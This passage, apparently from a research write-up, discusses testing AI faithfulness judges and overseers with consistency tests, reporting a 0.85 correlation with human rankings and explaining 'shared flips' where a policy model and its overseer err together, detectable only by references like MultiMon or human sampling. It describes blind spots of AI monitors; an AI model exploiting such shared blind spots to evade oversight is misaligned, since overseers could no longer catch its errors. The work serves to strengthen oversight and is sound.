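- The expected effect applies to that particular text.

Only about 57% of the potential cases met all three conditions, most often because the text didn't contain the planned change. GPT-5.2 decided which cases met the conditions by a vote of three runs, and it could have shared some errors with the model that wrote the tests. Still, the resulting tests ranked 11 faithfulness judges much as human labels did (correlation 0.85). This is good evidence that consistency tests can help compare judges, but a ranking doesn't reveal errors that all the judges share.

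When developers don't know of a relation between the inputs, they need a reference that distinguishes between things the policy and overseer treat as the same. MultiMon, for example, uses a second text encoder as its reference.

Finding shared flips and testing whether a judge can solve the task itself both require some trusted answers. A person can at least estimate how common the flips are by checking a small random sample. If they check 100 random complement pairs and find 4 shared flips, the true rate is probably between 1% and 10%. The sample has to include pairs on which both models looked consistent and confident, because the other tests would miss them.
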